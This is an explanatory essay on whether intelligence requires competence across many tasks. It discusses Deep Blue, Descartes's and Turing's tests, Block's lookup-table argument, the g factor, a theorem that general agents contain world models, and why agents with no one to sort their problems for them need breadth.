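# Does general intelligence require competence across a wide range of tasks?

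## What does it mean to say that intelligence requires generality?

General intelligence is the ability to deal with many different kinds of problems. Psychologists apply the phrase to people, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) apply it to machines, usually to contrast a system that can do almost any task with one that does a single job well. Many philosophers and AI researchers also hold that a system good at only one kind of task is not intelligent in the full sense, however good it is at that task. Their opponents reply that a good enough specialist, or a team of specialists, can do whatever a generalist does. General intelligence requires breadth by definition, since "general" means broad. The dispute is over whether intelligence itself requires breadth, which would make the word "general" redundant.

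The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in May 1997. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997) dismissed the popular complaint that the machine merely searched blindly through millions of moves. He argued that whatever goes on in a grandmaster's brain would look just as blind if somebody wrote it out as a program. His own complaint was that Deep Blue was too narrow. It could win a game, but it could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up or discuss the game it had just won. Bostrom and Yudkowsky add in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that it could not even play draughts (checkers). Draughts is a simpler game played on the same board, but nobody had built Deep Blue to play it.

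Describing that failure exactly takes a few terms. An agent is anything that acts towards goals, whether a person, an animal or a program.

| Term | Meaning | In Deep Blue's case |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A kind of problem with some standard of success, such as playing chess or repairing a pipe | Playing chess |
| Generality, or breadth | How wide a range of different tasks an agent can handle | Minimal: chess and nothing else |
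| Capability | How difficult a problem an agent can solve, whatever the range of its tasks | Very high: it beat the world champion |
| Specialised competence | High performance on one task or a few related ones, with little or none elsewhere | All the competence it had |
| Adaptability | The ability to acquire competence at a task the agent could not do before | None: for draughts, engineers would have had to build another program |

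A system can have high capability and low generality, as Deep Blue did, or high generality and low capability. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, observe that people are used to the first combination in savants, who are brilliant at a few things, but seldom think of the second, such as an assistant that can do a very wide range of things provided that all of them are simple.

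Adaptability is harder to distinguish from generality. Bostrom and Yudkowsky note that bees build hives and beavers build dams, and neither can learn to do what the other does, whereas a human who watches them can learn both. A human who has not yet watched them can do neither. She is already adaptable, but she gains breadth only as she learns each task. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book on AI risk, describes two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises each route she needs, and Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her own routes, and both women would pass a test limited to those routes, but Beth is better equipped to find an unfamiliar address.

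Writers use the word "generality" differently. The advice on If Anyone Builds It is to judge generality by how much a system learns, not how much it knows, which makes adaptability central to generality. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) also values the speed of learning new tasks, but proposes it as a replacement for generality. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) similarly defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether to call the ability to learn "generality". Breadth of competence and the ability to learn still need separate names, because a machine with a thousand hand-made routines could perform many tasks without being able to learn anything, whereas a newborn child can do very little but can learn a great deal.

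### Three claims

People who say that intelligence requires generality may mean any of three things, and they often run them together.

The *definitional claim* is that breadth is part of what the word "intelligence" means. McDermott comes close to this when he writes that the essence of intelligence "would seem to be breadth". Anyone who accepts the claim can conclude without further experiments that Deep Blue falls short, because it plays only chess. But McDermott ends by calling Deep Blue a "little bit" intelligent, which suggests that he thinks breadth adds to intelligence by degrees and is not strictly required.

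A definition of this sort is a proposal for making a vague everyday word more precise. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in judging such proposals as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, rather than right or wrong. The criteria are closeness to ordinary use, exactness, simplicity and fruitfulness for science. Chen applies them to six definitions of intelligence: scoring well on IQ tests, solving complex problems, maximising reward, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently, and predicting. An extended version of the last meets the criteria best, in Chen's assessment. Several of the six do not mention breadth, so someone can deny that intelligence requires generality by definition without making a factual error, though they may be departing from how most people use the word.

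The *evidential claim* is that breadth is the best sign of intelligence, whatever intelligence turns out to be. A single success can always be explained in some other way, such as by luck, a trick or a memorised answer. Each further success at an unrelated task makes those explanations less likely. Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued roughly this in a *Nature* commentary in early 2026, which is summarised in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy site Daily Nous. They wrote that no single test is decisive, but that evidence accumulates, for machines as it does for other people. In the discussion below that summary, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that a large enough table of stored answers could in principle pass every such test with no intelligence at all. He therefore rejects broad performance as a definition of intelligence, but he allows the inference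 from performance to intelligence in an unassisted human being, because there the observer also knows what kind of thing is producing the answers. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus worries instead that standard benchmarks test specific capabilities under controlled conditions and so may not show breadth at all.

The *practical claim* is that an agent needs breadth to succeed in the world. It concerns what happens when a narrow agent meets other kinds of problems, not what a word means or how an observer might recognise a mind. Deep Blue never faced such problems because people gave it only chess. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) imagine a chess program that has to find its way to city hall, and a self-driving car with a chessboard in front of its camera. Neither could even begin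 its task. Humans, by contrast, do millions of different things just to feed themselves, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out, and our ancestors faced few of those problems in anything like their present form.

Someone can hold any one of these claims and deny the other two. Suppose a lexicographer, a psychologist and an engineer are discussing Deep Blue's win at chess. The lexicographer denies that the machine is intelligent, because English speakers don't use the word for something that only plays chess. She can still think breadth is poor evidence of intelligence, since a fraud with enough stored answers could display it. Similarly, being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means, but people often judge whether a man is a bachelor by looking for a ring. She can also think that narrow machines manage perfectly well in the world. The psychologist uses "intelligence" to mean the quality of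 someone's thinking, which a mind might apply to only one subject. He can't observe thinking directly, so he looks for success across unrelated tasks. But he doubts that managing in the world takes breadth, because bees flourish without it. The engineer is happy to call Deep Blue intelligent, and she thinks one very hard win is better evidence than a hundred easy ones. But she wouldn't leave it, or any other one-task machine, to run a household alone for a year, because she thinks managing in the world does take breadth.

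Different evidence also bears on each claim. A finding that specialised programs beat broad ones at the tasks they specialise in would count against the practical claim but not the definitional one. A system that performed well across many tasks without being intelligent would count against the evidential claim. It would also count against the definitional claim if breadth is taken to be the whole meaning of intelligence rather than part of it.

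### How general is general?

None of the three claims requires an agent that can do everything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that no finite agent can have universal competence, meaning success at every possible task in every possible setting. Almost all of a human being's plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space. Humans also cannot sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Generality requires a wide range of competence, not a complete one. In a well-known definition, for instance, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in "a wide range of environments".

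Treating a wide range of tasks as if it meant every task has caused trouble. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, accused the AI researcher Yann LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, answer that humans have neither. They argue that evolution fitted people to the tasks that mattered for survival, and that people feel general only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. This is a good argument against the claim that human intelligence is universal, but a much weaker one against the claim that it is wide, and they themselves grant that humans can accomplish or quickly learn a wide range of things.

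Breadth also comes in degrees. A variant of the first algorithm behind the Go program AlphaGo broke records in chess, and the same algorithm excelled at Atari video games. *If Anyone Builds It* counts these methods as more general than the chess computer Deep Blue, although none of them could do an everyday task such as fetching milk from the shop. Some classifications nevertheless treat generality as all or nothing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for AI systems, contrasts a scheme by Morris and colleagues, who sort systems into narrow and general, with one by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who object to the two-way split and propose five levels. At their fourth level an agent can operate across the majority of human cognitive domains, and at the fifth across all of them.

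Five levels still suggest a single scale, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that there is one. The number of possible goals and settings is enormous, and nobody has a neutral way to sort and weight them. If one agent handles languages and law and another handles plumbing and navigation, there may be no fact about which is broader. This rules out a precise score, but some comparisons are still clear. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. A person can play chess, though much worse than Deep Blue, and can also play draughts and repair a pipe. Her range includes the machine's and much more, so no weighting of the tasks could make the machine broader.

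### The g factor

Psychology's measure of general intelligence, *g*, is based on differences between people. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed *g* as a single underlying variable to account for the pattern. Across many sets of tests, populations and cultures, one component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). But Hernández-Orallo and colleagues explain that test designers avoid questions that everybody or nobody can answer, because these don't distinguish between people. *g* therefore doesn't reflect the abilities that all humans share, which include much of what makes humans broad. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also cites evidence of a *g* factor in mice, but this doesn't mean that mice are as general as humans.

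A person's score on *g* does not show how evenly her abilities are spread, because the score is essentially a weighted average. On four equally weighted tests, someone who scores ten points above the mean on all four has the same average as someone who scores twenty above on two and exactly at the mean on the others. Individuals can also be general in a sample that has no dominant general factor. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 23 maze puzzles to 496 people and found no factor that explained more than 12.3 per cent of the variance. Some of these people were still very general in the researchers' sense, which means they solved nearly all the mazes up to some level of difficulty and few beyond it.

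The way abilities are related across people may not describe how they are related within one person. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, tested 101 young adults on nine tasks of speed and memory, on about a hundred days each. They used an index that reaches 3 when all nine tasks depend equally on one common factor. The index was 2.93 between people. Within individuals, from day to day, it averaged 2.08, and only 1.06 after the researchers removed longer-term trends such as improvement with practice. So correlated scores across people don't establish that any one person has one general ability. The study does not measure anyone's generality, though, because daily variation in performance is different from breadth of ability.

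*Extended Intelligence* (2022) is more critical of *g*, arguing that it measures a disposition to do well on tests in classroom-like settings and that there is no disposition to perform tasks in general. The second claim is a sound objection to universal competence, but it leaves room for generality over some stated range, which the paper allows. The gap between test scores and general competence is even wider for machines. Language models already beat the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that such scores at best correlate with other abilities in humans, which is no reason to expect the same correlation in a machine.

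### The case for specialists

The main objection to requiring generality is that specialised competence can substitute for breadth. Goldfeder and colleagues hold that an agent with limited resources does better to devote them to the tasks that matter, and that people who want many tasks done can combine specialists, with one system to fold proteins and another to fold laundry. The practical claim is the most vulnerable to this objection. If the objection is right, Deep Blue's inability to play draughts was not a defect, because anyone who wanted to play draughts could use a draughts program.

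## Why has breadth been taken as the mark of intelligence, and can it be faked?

The idea that breadth is the best sign of intelligence goes back at least to Descartes. In *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he imagined a machine that looked like a human and imitated human actions as closely as possible. He thought two tests could still distinguish it from a real person. The first is conversation. The machine might cry out when touched in a certain spot, but it could not arrange words in new ways to answer whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. The second is action in general. The machine might do several things as well as people do, or better, but it would inevitably fail at others, and those failures would reveal that it did not act from knowledge.

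### Descartes's universal instrument

Descartes expected these failures because he contrasted two ways of producing behaviour. Reason is a "universal instrument", which a person can use in any situation. A machine needs a particular arrangement of its parts for each particular action. His argument has five steps:

1. A machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each kind of action.
2. Life calls for more kinds of action than any machine has arrangements for.
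3. So every machine will fail at something an ordinary person can manage.
4. A being with reason can use it in every kind of situation.
5. So if something does a few tasks brilliantly and fails at others where reason would have helped, it is not using reason for any of them.

The first three steps predict that machines will be narrow, and the last two explain why narrowness reveals that something is a machine. Someone could accept either group without the other. Descartes made the prediction cautiously, calling it "morally impossible" for a machine to have enough arrangements for all the events of life. At the time, that phrase meant impossible in practice, not contradictory.

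He applied the same reasoning to animals. He granted that many animals show more skill than people at some things, but observed that the same animals show none at many others. He denied that their skill proves they have minds, because if it did, they would have more mind than any human being and would outdo people at everything else too. He compared them to a clock, which is made only of wheels and springs but measures time more accurately than a person can. Someone who dismisses Deep Blue's chess as evidence of intelligence because the machine can't play draughts is reasoning in much the same way.

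This argument depends on step 4, which is less secure than it looks. Descartes observed that human reason works on many subjects, and he assumed that any other mind's would too. Anyone who thinks a mind could be excellent at one thing and useless at the rest will reject that assumption. The example of the clock won't persuade them, because there are other reasons to doubt that a clock has a mind.

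Later machines put step 1 in doubt. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing explained that a digital computer follows a table of instructions held in its store, so people can give it a different job by changing the table, without changing the hardware. Turing called such machines universal because one of them, with enough storage and speed, can mimic any machine that moves between separate, definite states.

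One set of instructions can cover cases that nobody listed. The rules of long multiplication, for example, work for any two numbers, including pairs that no one has ever multiplied. This answers a defender of Descartes who could object that somebody still has to write a new table for each job, so that the special arrangement has only moved from the wheels into the instructions. Turing pointed out that a computer can repeat the same few instructions until some condition holds, so the number of things it can do is not limited by the number of instructions it contains. Computers also had plenty of possible arrangements. By Turing's estimate, the one then working at Manchester had a number of possible states that would take about fifty thousand digits to write out. This does not prove that a machine could cope with all the events of life, but it removes Descartes's reason for thinking that none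 could.

### Can a test prove reason, or only disprove it?

Most commentators take Descartes's tests to work in both directions, so that passing them would show that a machine had reason. On that reading, he badly underestimated what machines could imitate. Newman (2001), in *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bete Machine Doctrine*, argues that the tests can show that behaviour is mechanical but can't prove that it comes from reason.

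In Newman's account, Descartes accepted that a machine and a reasoning person could behave in outwardly identical ways, just as the last domino in a row falls the same way whether a lever or a hand pushed the first. Descartes asked his readers to imagine a machine made by God, with more kinds of movement than he could think of himself. Newman concludes that Descartes thought machines were limited in how they produce behaviour. On this view, a machine cannot act for a purpose of its own, however purposeful it looks.

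Newman reconstructs the test for animals as a proof by contradiction. It begins by assuming that an animal used reason to do something that looks reasoned. Since reason is a universal instrument, the animal should also reason in many other situations, as far as its body allows. If experiments repeatedly fail to find it doing so, the assumption was wrong.

His example is the *Sphex* wasp, as a 1963 book on the brain described it. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to the entrance of her burrow, goes in to inspect, comes out and pulls the cricket inside. This routine looks thoughtful until somebody changes a detail. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again, and on one occasion this happened forty times.

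A letter Descartes wrote in 1646 counts against Newman's reading. In it, he says that spoken words or other signs can assure an observer that a body contains a thinking soul, if they concern particular topics and don't express a passion such as hunger or fear. This sounds like a test that a speaker can pass. Newman answers that Descartes proposes such a test nowhere else, and that this passage is too brief to settle whether he thought every possible machine would fail it.

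The two readings give breadth different weight. If the tests work in both directions, a broad performance is evidence of intelligence. If Newman is right, a narrow performance counts against intelligence, but a broad one shows only that the observer has not yet found a task the machine fails. Newman also accepts the objection that people don't always use reason when they could, so a failure isn't proof that intelligence is missing. A surgeon who falls for an obvious fraud hasn't shown that her surgery was mechanical. Failures are better evidence when they are many, persist after repeated chances, and occur on tasks that the same kind of thinking should have handled easily.

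### Asking about anything

A test for breadth has to sample a huge range of tasks without listing them all. Turing's solution was to let an interrogator ask about anything. He thought that "Can machines think?" was too vague to answer, and that settling it by the ordinary meanings of the words would take something like an opinion poll. He replaced the question with a game in which the interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which.

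Turing chose questions and answers because the method let the interrogator ask about almost any field of human activity. His sample questions include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a sum with two five-digit numbers and a chess problem. Typed messages also exclude what he considered irrelevant. He did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

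Turing admitted that a machine might think very differently from a human being and lose the game for that reason, just as a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow arithmetic. So a machine that loses may still be able to think. But Turing said this difficulty need not trouble anyone if a machine could play well. Descartes, as Newman reads him, held almost the reverse view, that failure exposes a machine while success leaves the matter open.

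Open questioning works because the machine's builders don't know what the interrogator will ask, so it works less well if they can guess. In *General intelligence test*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong wrote that he would not accept a win at Turing's game as definitive evidence of general intelligence if the builders had designed the machine specifically to win it. The number of possible conversations is enormous, but people produce millions of examples every hour, and Armstrong suspected that a fairly clever program might use them to talk as well as a person without being able to do much else.

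Armstrong proposed testing systems outside the areas they were built for. He defines a general intelligence as one that doesn't perform stupidly in a new environment. The tester should not announce the task in advance, and may change the rules halfway through or even cheat, because a pass reveals more when there are fewer restrictions on what the test might be. One suggestion in the discussion below his post is to give a program built for conversation control of mechanical arms and see whether it can catch a ball. Success would be strong evidence of generality, provided nobody had secretly added a ball-catching module.

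Several commenters complained that Armstrong had not defined "stupidly", and that people also do badly in unfamiliar situations. He had acknowledged in the post that humans are stupid in many areas and that general intelligence is a matter of degree, and he conceded in the discussion that his criteria are unfair to the machine. A system might be quite general and still fail the test, so the proposal is better at ruling out systems that only appear intelligent than at finding every intelligent one.

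To test a system outside its area of competence, a tester has to know where that area ends, and this has become more difficult since he wrote. It was easy with Deep Blue, but it is much harder with a system trained on a large part of the public internet, because almost any written question may resemble something in the training data. The tester can invent a game with new rules or use events that happened after the training, but has to check that the novelty isn't superficial, as it would be in a familiar puzzle with the names changed.

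### A table of every reply

Armstrong's concern about secretly added modules means that to judge how general a system is, an observer needs to know where its behaviour came from as well as what the behaviour is. The philosopher Ned Block defends a stronger version of this view in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He calls it *psychologism*, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation even if only one of them was intelligent.

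Block is arguing against behaviourists, who define intelligence by what a system does or would do. In an essay excerpted in edX's *24.09x Minds and Machines*, he treats Turing's game as an influential definition of that kind. This is a little unfair to Turing, who said he was replacing the question of whether machines can think instead of defining its terms. But many people have used the game as a definition, and Block's argument applies to them.

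Block's example is a machine that only looks up stored answers, like the table in Tim Maudlin's objection to defining intelligence as broad performance. Suppose a team of programmers writes down every sensible conversation that lasts an hour. When the judge types an opening remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with that remark and types the next line. When the judge replies, it finds one that begins with those three lines and types the fourth. Every reply makes sense, whatever the topic, because a person wrote it. Yet the machine understands none of them, and Block concluded that it has the intelligence of a toaster.

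The most common reply is that nobody could build such a machine. Suppose the judge can choose from a thousand sensible remarks at each of thirty turns. The conversation could then take 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, different routes. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if every atom could store a whole conversation, the table would cover only one route in ten billion. A judge who chose remarks at random would almost certainly say something that wasn't in it.

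Block answers that the machine only has to be conceivable. He is arguing about what intelligence is, and a definition that misclassifies a conceivable case is wrong. His opponent could add a condition, defining intelligence as the ability to converse sensibly without storing every conversation in advance. But this condition concerns what happens inside the machine, so anyone who adds it has accepted part of Block's point.

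The size of the table matters much more to the evidential claim, which concerns what probably explains a machine's broad competence. A table larger than the universe is not a plausible explanation. But the calculation of its size assumes that the judge is unpredictable. If most judges ask the same few hundred questions, a much smaller table will fool most of them, which is why Armstrong wanted the test to be a surprise.

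Another reply is that the programmers must have understood every subject the table covers in order to write sensible answers. The machine's conversation would then be evidence of the programmers' intelligence, just as a wise letter is evidence of its writer's wisdom. Block agreed that the programmers deserved the credit. A commenter on Armstrong's post makes a similar point about adaptability. A table carved in stone could contain all the knowledge needed to win Turing's game, but it could not adapt to anything, so its designers must have done the adapting. This explains why the table seems unintelligent even though it gives good answers on every subject: it cannot adapt.

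*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block's paper, agrees that the machine isn't intelligent but blames its linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings. If that is right, a behaviourist can call the machine unintelligent without looking inside it. The machine's replies might fall short in some areas. For example, it can't use a table written last year to tell the judge who won this morning's match, and the table can't contain the solution to a problem that its authors couldn't solve, except by luck. Someone defending Block could imagine cleverer authors and a larger table, with replies to everything a camera and a microphone might pick up. Each change removes a difference in behaviour but makes the table even more impossible to build.

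### What broad success requires an agent to know

A machine that is too small to store every answer has to work some of them out, and for that it needs information about whatever the answers depend on. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a similar theorem about acting rather than talking. They were responding to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model. He thought an agent could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without any internal representation of the world. The theorem leaves open why an agent would need to pursue many goals in the first place.

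The theorem concerns an agent in a simplified world with a finite number of states, such as a robot's location in the kitchen or the hall. In every state the agent can choose between at least two actions. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, called a transition probability. The agent can always see which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other. A *world model* is information that lets an agent predict the results of its actions, which in this setting means good estimates of the transition probabilities. The agent's *policy* is its complete rule for choosing actions, given its goal and everything that has happened so far.

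Two numbers describe how competent the agent is. *Goal depth*, written *n*, is the number of sub-goals the agent has to achieve in sequence. A robot that must clean the kitchen, then clean the living room, then return to its charger has a goal of depth 3. If a goal offers alternatives, such as repairing a broken machine or fetching an engineer, its depth is that of the longest alternative.

The *failure rate*, *δ*, limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible agent. For every goal of depth up to *n*, its chance of success must be at least (1 − *δ*) times the best chance any agent could have. If the best possible chance is 80 per cent and the failure rate is 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 60 per cent of the time. An agent with a failure rate of zero can still fail often if the best possible chance is low.

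Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who can observe the policy of such an agent can use it to estimate every transition probability. If the true probability is *p*, the error in the estimate is at most

√[ 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ]

for any depth greater than 1 and any failure rate below 1. Take a transition that happens half the time, so that *p* = 0.5, and an agent that can handle goals of depth 101. If its failure rate is zero, the bound is √(0.5/100), or about 0.07. The estimate must therefore lie between about 0.43 and 0.57. If the failure rate is 0.5, the bound rises only to √(0.5/50), which is 0.1. A long goal depth can make up for a good deal of failure.

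The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens half the time. Its goal is to push the door on 50 separate occasions and have it open either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. The robot's first action must show which result it is aiming for. Each push uses two sub-goals, one for getting to the door and pushing it and one for the outcome. The first action adds one more, so the goal has a depth of 101.

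A perfect agent will bet on more than 10 openings when *k* is 10, and on at most 40 when *k* is 40. As an observer raises *k* one step at a time, the agent switches bets at 25, and 25 out of 50 gives the right probability, 0.5. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the worse bet as long as that bet is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. With this door, it must switch somewhere between 23 and 27, so the estimate falls between 0.46 and 0.54. The general bound is looser because it has to hold for every probability and every failure rate.

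The proof uses only a small set of these either-or goals to estimate one probability, so the agent does not have to be good at every goal. The researchers suggest that this may help explain why AI systems sometimes have abilities that nobody trained them for. A system that learns enough about its world to do well on a few simple tasks may already have the information it needs for many others.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. For a transition that happens once in a hundred attempts, an agent with no failures at depth 101 could leave an error of about 0.014, which is larger than the transition's probability of 0.01. An agent can therefore be close to the best possible on a wide range of goals and still not know whether an event is rare or impossible. Richens and colleagues note that longer goals and higher success rates require a more detailed model.

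They also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have a world model. Suppose the robot's only goal is to open a door with one push, and it can push high or low. It has to know which push works better, but not whether the two pushes work 90 and 60 per cent of the time or 9 and 6 per cent. In the extreme case, all actions are equally good for every one-step goal, so an agent can choose optimally without its policy containing any information about how likely each outcome is.

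### Experiments and a 2026 extension

Real agents don't usually meet the theorem's conditions, since they may do well at most goals and fail completely at a few. To test what happens then, Richens and colleagues trained agents on records of 500 to 10,000 random steps through an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. They then used a simplified version of their procedure to recover the transition probabilities from each agent's choices.

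The agents failed completely at some goals no matter how much training they had, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. The procedure still worked well on average, and better agents gave more accurate models, as the theorem would suggest. With goal depth set to 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000.

However, the agents in the experiment already had explicit world models, because the researchers had designed them to learn the transition probabilities and use these to plan. The procedure used only the agents' choices and not their internal models, so the experiment fairly tests whether an observer can recover a model from behaviour. The conclusion that an agent built without a model will develop one rests on the theorem, not on the experiment.

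The theorem also assumes that the agent never acts at random and can see the whole state of its world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. An agent that sometimes chooses at random still reveals the transition probabilities if its failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the two bets every time would do at least half as well as the best possible agent, but its choices would reveal nothing. Randomness also weakens the guarantee. For the door that opens half the time, with 50 pushes and no failures, the bound rises from about 0.07 to about 0.11.

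The result also extends to agents that can't see everything, even in a world where every state looks the same and the agent never knows where it is. Cifuentes explains that in the goals his proof uses, the agent needs to make only one good decision, the choice between the two bets. After that it can wander at random and will pass through the relevant state often enough, since nothing penalises it for taking a long time. The agent may even achieve its goal without being able to tell that it has.

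This result depends on the goals referring to real states of the world, such as the door being open, rather than to what the agent observes. If the goals referred only to observations, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the transition probabilities. Cifuentes left open how much of the world an observer could recover in less extreme cases. He also showed that, for an agent that can see its world and doesn't act at random, goals with only two alternatives are enough. The original proof used goals with a huge number of alternatives.

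### Does the theorem answer Block?

The theorem doesn't answer Block, although it may seem to show that an agent can't succeed broadly unless it understands its world. A lookup table that lists the best action for every goal and every possible history also has a policy. An observer could offer it the same bets, watch where its choices switch and calculate the same transition probabilities. By the theorem's standard the table contains a world model, although it only looks up entries.

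Richens and colleagues say they have proved that a world model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. They make no claim about what the agent knows in a deeper sense. But their paper also says that a general agent must have *learned* a world model, which is stronger than what they proved. The theorem applies to any policy that is good enough, whatever its origin, including a table filled in by somebody else, who would then have done the learning instead of the agent.

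The theorem does limit what an impostor can fake, because an agent can't get close to the best possible performance on these goals through tricks unrelated to how its world works. The table only imitates thinking, but the information it holds about the world is real, and its makers must have got that information from somewhere or been extraordinarily lucky. This supports a modest version of the evidential claim. Broad success over many steps is good evidence that information about the world has gone into the agent, though not proof that the agent reasons with it. Whether anything more is going on inside depends on things the theorem doesn't cover, such as how compactly the agent stores the information and whether it can combine it in new ways.

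The theorem also concerns a limited kind of breadth, in which the agent must handle many goals but they can all lie within one small world. A robot that worked only in a single warehouse could meet the conditions perfectly and have a good model of the warehouse, yet still be a specialist in everyday terms, useless anywhere else. The result therefore does not show that a system needs to be good at tasks as different as chess and plumbing to have a world model.

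In earlier work, Richens and Tom Everitt showed that an agent that adapts well to a large enough range of changes in its world must have learned a model of what causes what. Transition probabilities are not always enough for that. If a warning light and a fault always appear together, an agent can predict that it will see both without knowing whether the fault turns on the light or the light's faulty wiring causes the fault. But it needs to know which is true to predict what happens when somebody removes the bulb. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals in a familiar one. This gives some support to Armstrong's insistence on testing a system somewhere new.

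### Generality as evidence of consciousness

Some philosophers have also treated generality as evidence of consciousness, meaning that there is something it feels like to be the system. In 2020 Henry Shevlin proposed general intelligence, by which he meant robust, flexible and integrated thought and behaviour, as a rough guide to which artificial systems are most likely to be conscious. He hoped that people with different theories of consciousness could all use it. In 2023 David Chalmers argued that the broad abilities of large language models gave some limited reason to take the possibility of machine consciousness seriously, because many theorists regard the use of information across many domains as a sign of consciousness. He still thought the language models of the time were unlikely to be conscious. Neither philosopher claims that generality is the same as consciousness or guarantees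 it, or that an animal must be good at many tasks to feel pain.

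## Why would an agent that nobody chooses problems for need breadth?

The theorem about world models applies to agents that pursue many goals, but it does not explain why an agent would have to pursue many. One explanation is that a narrow agent depends on someone or something to give it the right problems, as Deep Blue depended on its engineers. An agent without that help has to deal with whatever problems arise.

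Imagine a caretaker who spends the winter alone at a remote weather station with a broken radio. One night a pipe bursts in the kitchen, and she cuts her hand badly while reaching for the valve. The next morning a plane drops a crate of drilling parts meant for another station instead of the batteries she expected. She has to deal with all three problems herself, because there is no plumber, nurse or supply clerk at the station.

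For the winter, the caretaker is an *ultimate agent*, meaning an agent whose problems nobody else selects, sorts or rephrases for it. There seems to be no standard statement of why such an agent needs breadth, although several writers defend parts of the case. A reconstruction has five steps:

1. A specialist succeeds only on problems of its own kind.
2. So something must match the specialist to those problems, such as a user, a designer, an employer or a stable environment.
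3. If another agent does the matching, something may have to match that agent to its problems too. The chain ends in an agent that nobody matches, the ultimate agent.
4. The world does not sort or label its problems.
5. So the ultimate agent must handle whatever comes, or fail.

This is an argument for the practical claim, not for the definitional or the evidential one.

### Who turns a situation into a problem?

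The first step is nearly true by definition, but specialists have a further weakness that makes the second step more pressing. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, the computer scientist John McCarthy called programs that embody an expert's knowledge of one field "brittle", because they are hard to extend beyond their intended scope and usually don't recognise their own limits. A program that diagnoses infections might go on recommending antibiotics to a patient with a broken leg, so somebody else has to notice that the problem is outside its field.

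The matching also involves more than sending each problem to the right expert. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, distinguishes well-structured problems from ill-structured ones. A well-structured problem, such as chess, has a definite starting point, a set of permitted moves and a clear test of success. Most problems in ordinary life lack at least one of these, and Roitblat argues that when people apply AI to such a problem, they usually turn it into a well-structured one first.

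Roitblat gives the example of Bongard problems, visual puzzles that each show two groups of six drawings. The solver has to say what feature the first group shares and the second lacks, and the feature could be almost anything visual. In 2018 a developer named Kharagorgiev got a neural network to do fairly well on these puzzles, but he changed the task. The network saw five drawings from each group and had to decide which of two further drawings belonged with the first group. He had first trained it on a million images made from 24 basic drawing units. Roitblat gives most of the credit for the result to Kharagorgiev, who had converted an open question into a choice between two answers.

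Roitblat calls everything that people contribute in this way "anthropogenic debt". For language models, he counts the training data, the number of layers in the network, the wording of the prompt and the selection of problems to solve. Much earlier, McCarthy had similarly complained in *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI* that researchers had redefined their field by leaving to humans parts of the task that the program should do.

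Some of the items on Roitblat's list have little to do with matching. The caretaker didn't design her own brain or choose her own schooling, but that doesn't make her dependent on anyone when the pipe bursts. A contribution counts against a machine's independence only if the machine needs it again for each new problem, as with a carefully written prompt. Roitblat cites a 2024 study that compared a language model's medical diagnoses with those of physicians, some of whom could consult the same model. The model did better working alone, which Roitblat attributes to the prompt the researchers had spent considerable time refining for it.

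Roitblat also thought that language models would be unable to solve problems that need a new insight and have no known answer. Later systems have solved such problems, but his point about structure still holds. Mathematicians have already given a famous conjecture an exact statement and a clear standard of proof. The caretaker, by contrast, starts with water on the kitchen floor. It could have come from a pipe, a leaking roof or melting snow, and she has to find the source to know whether the problem is plumbing.

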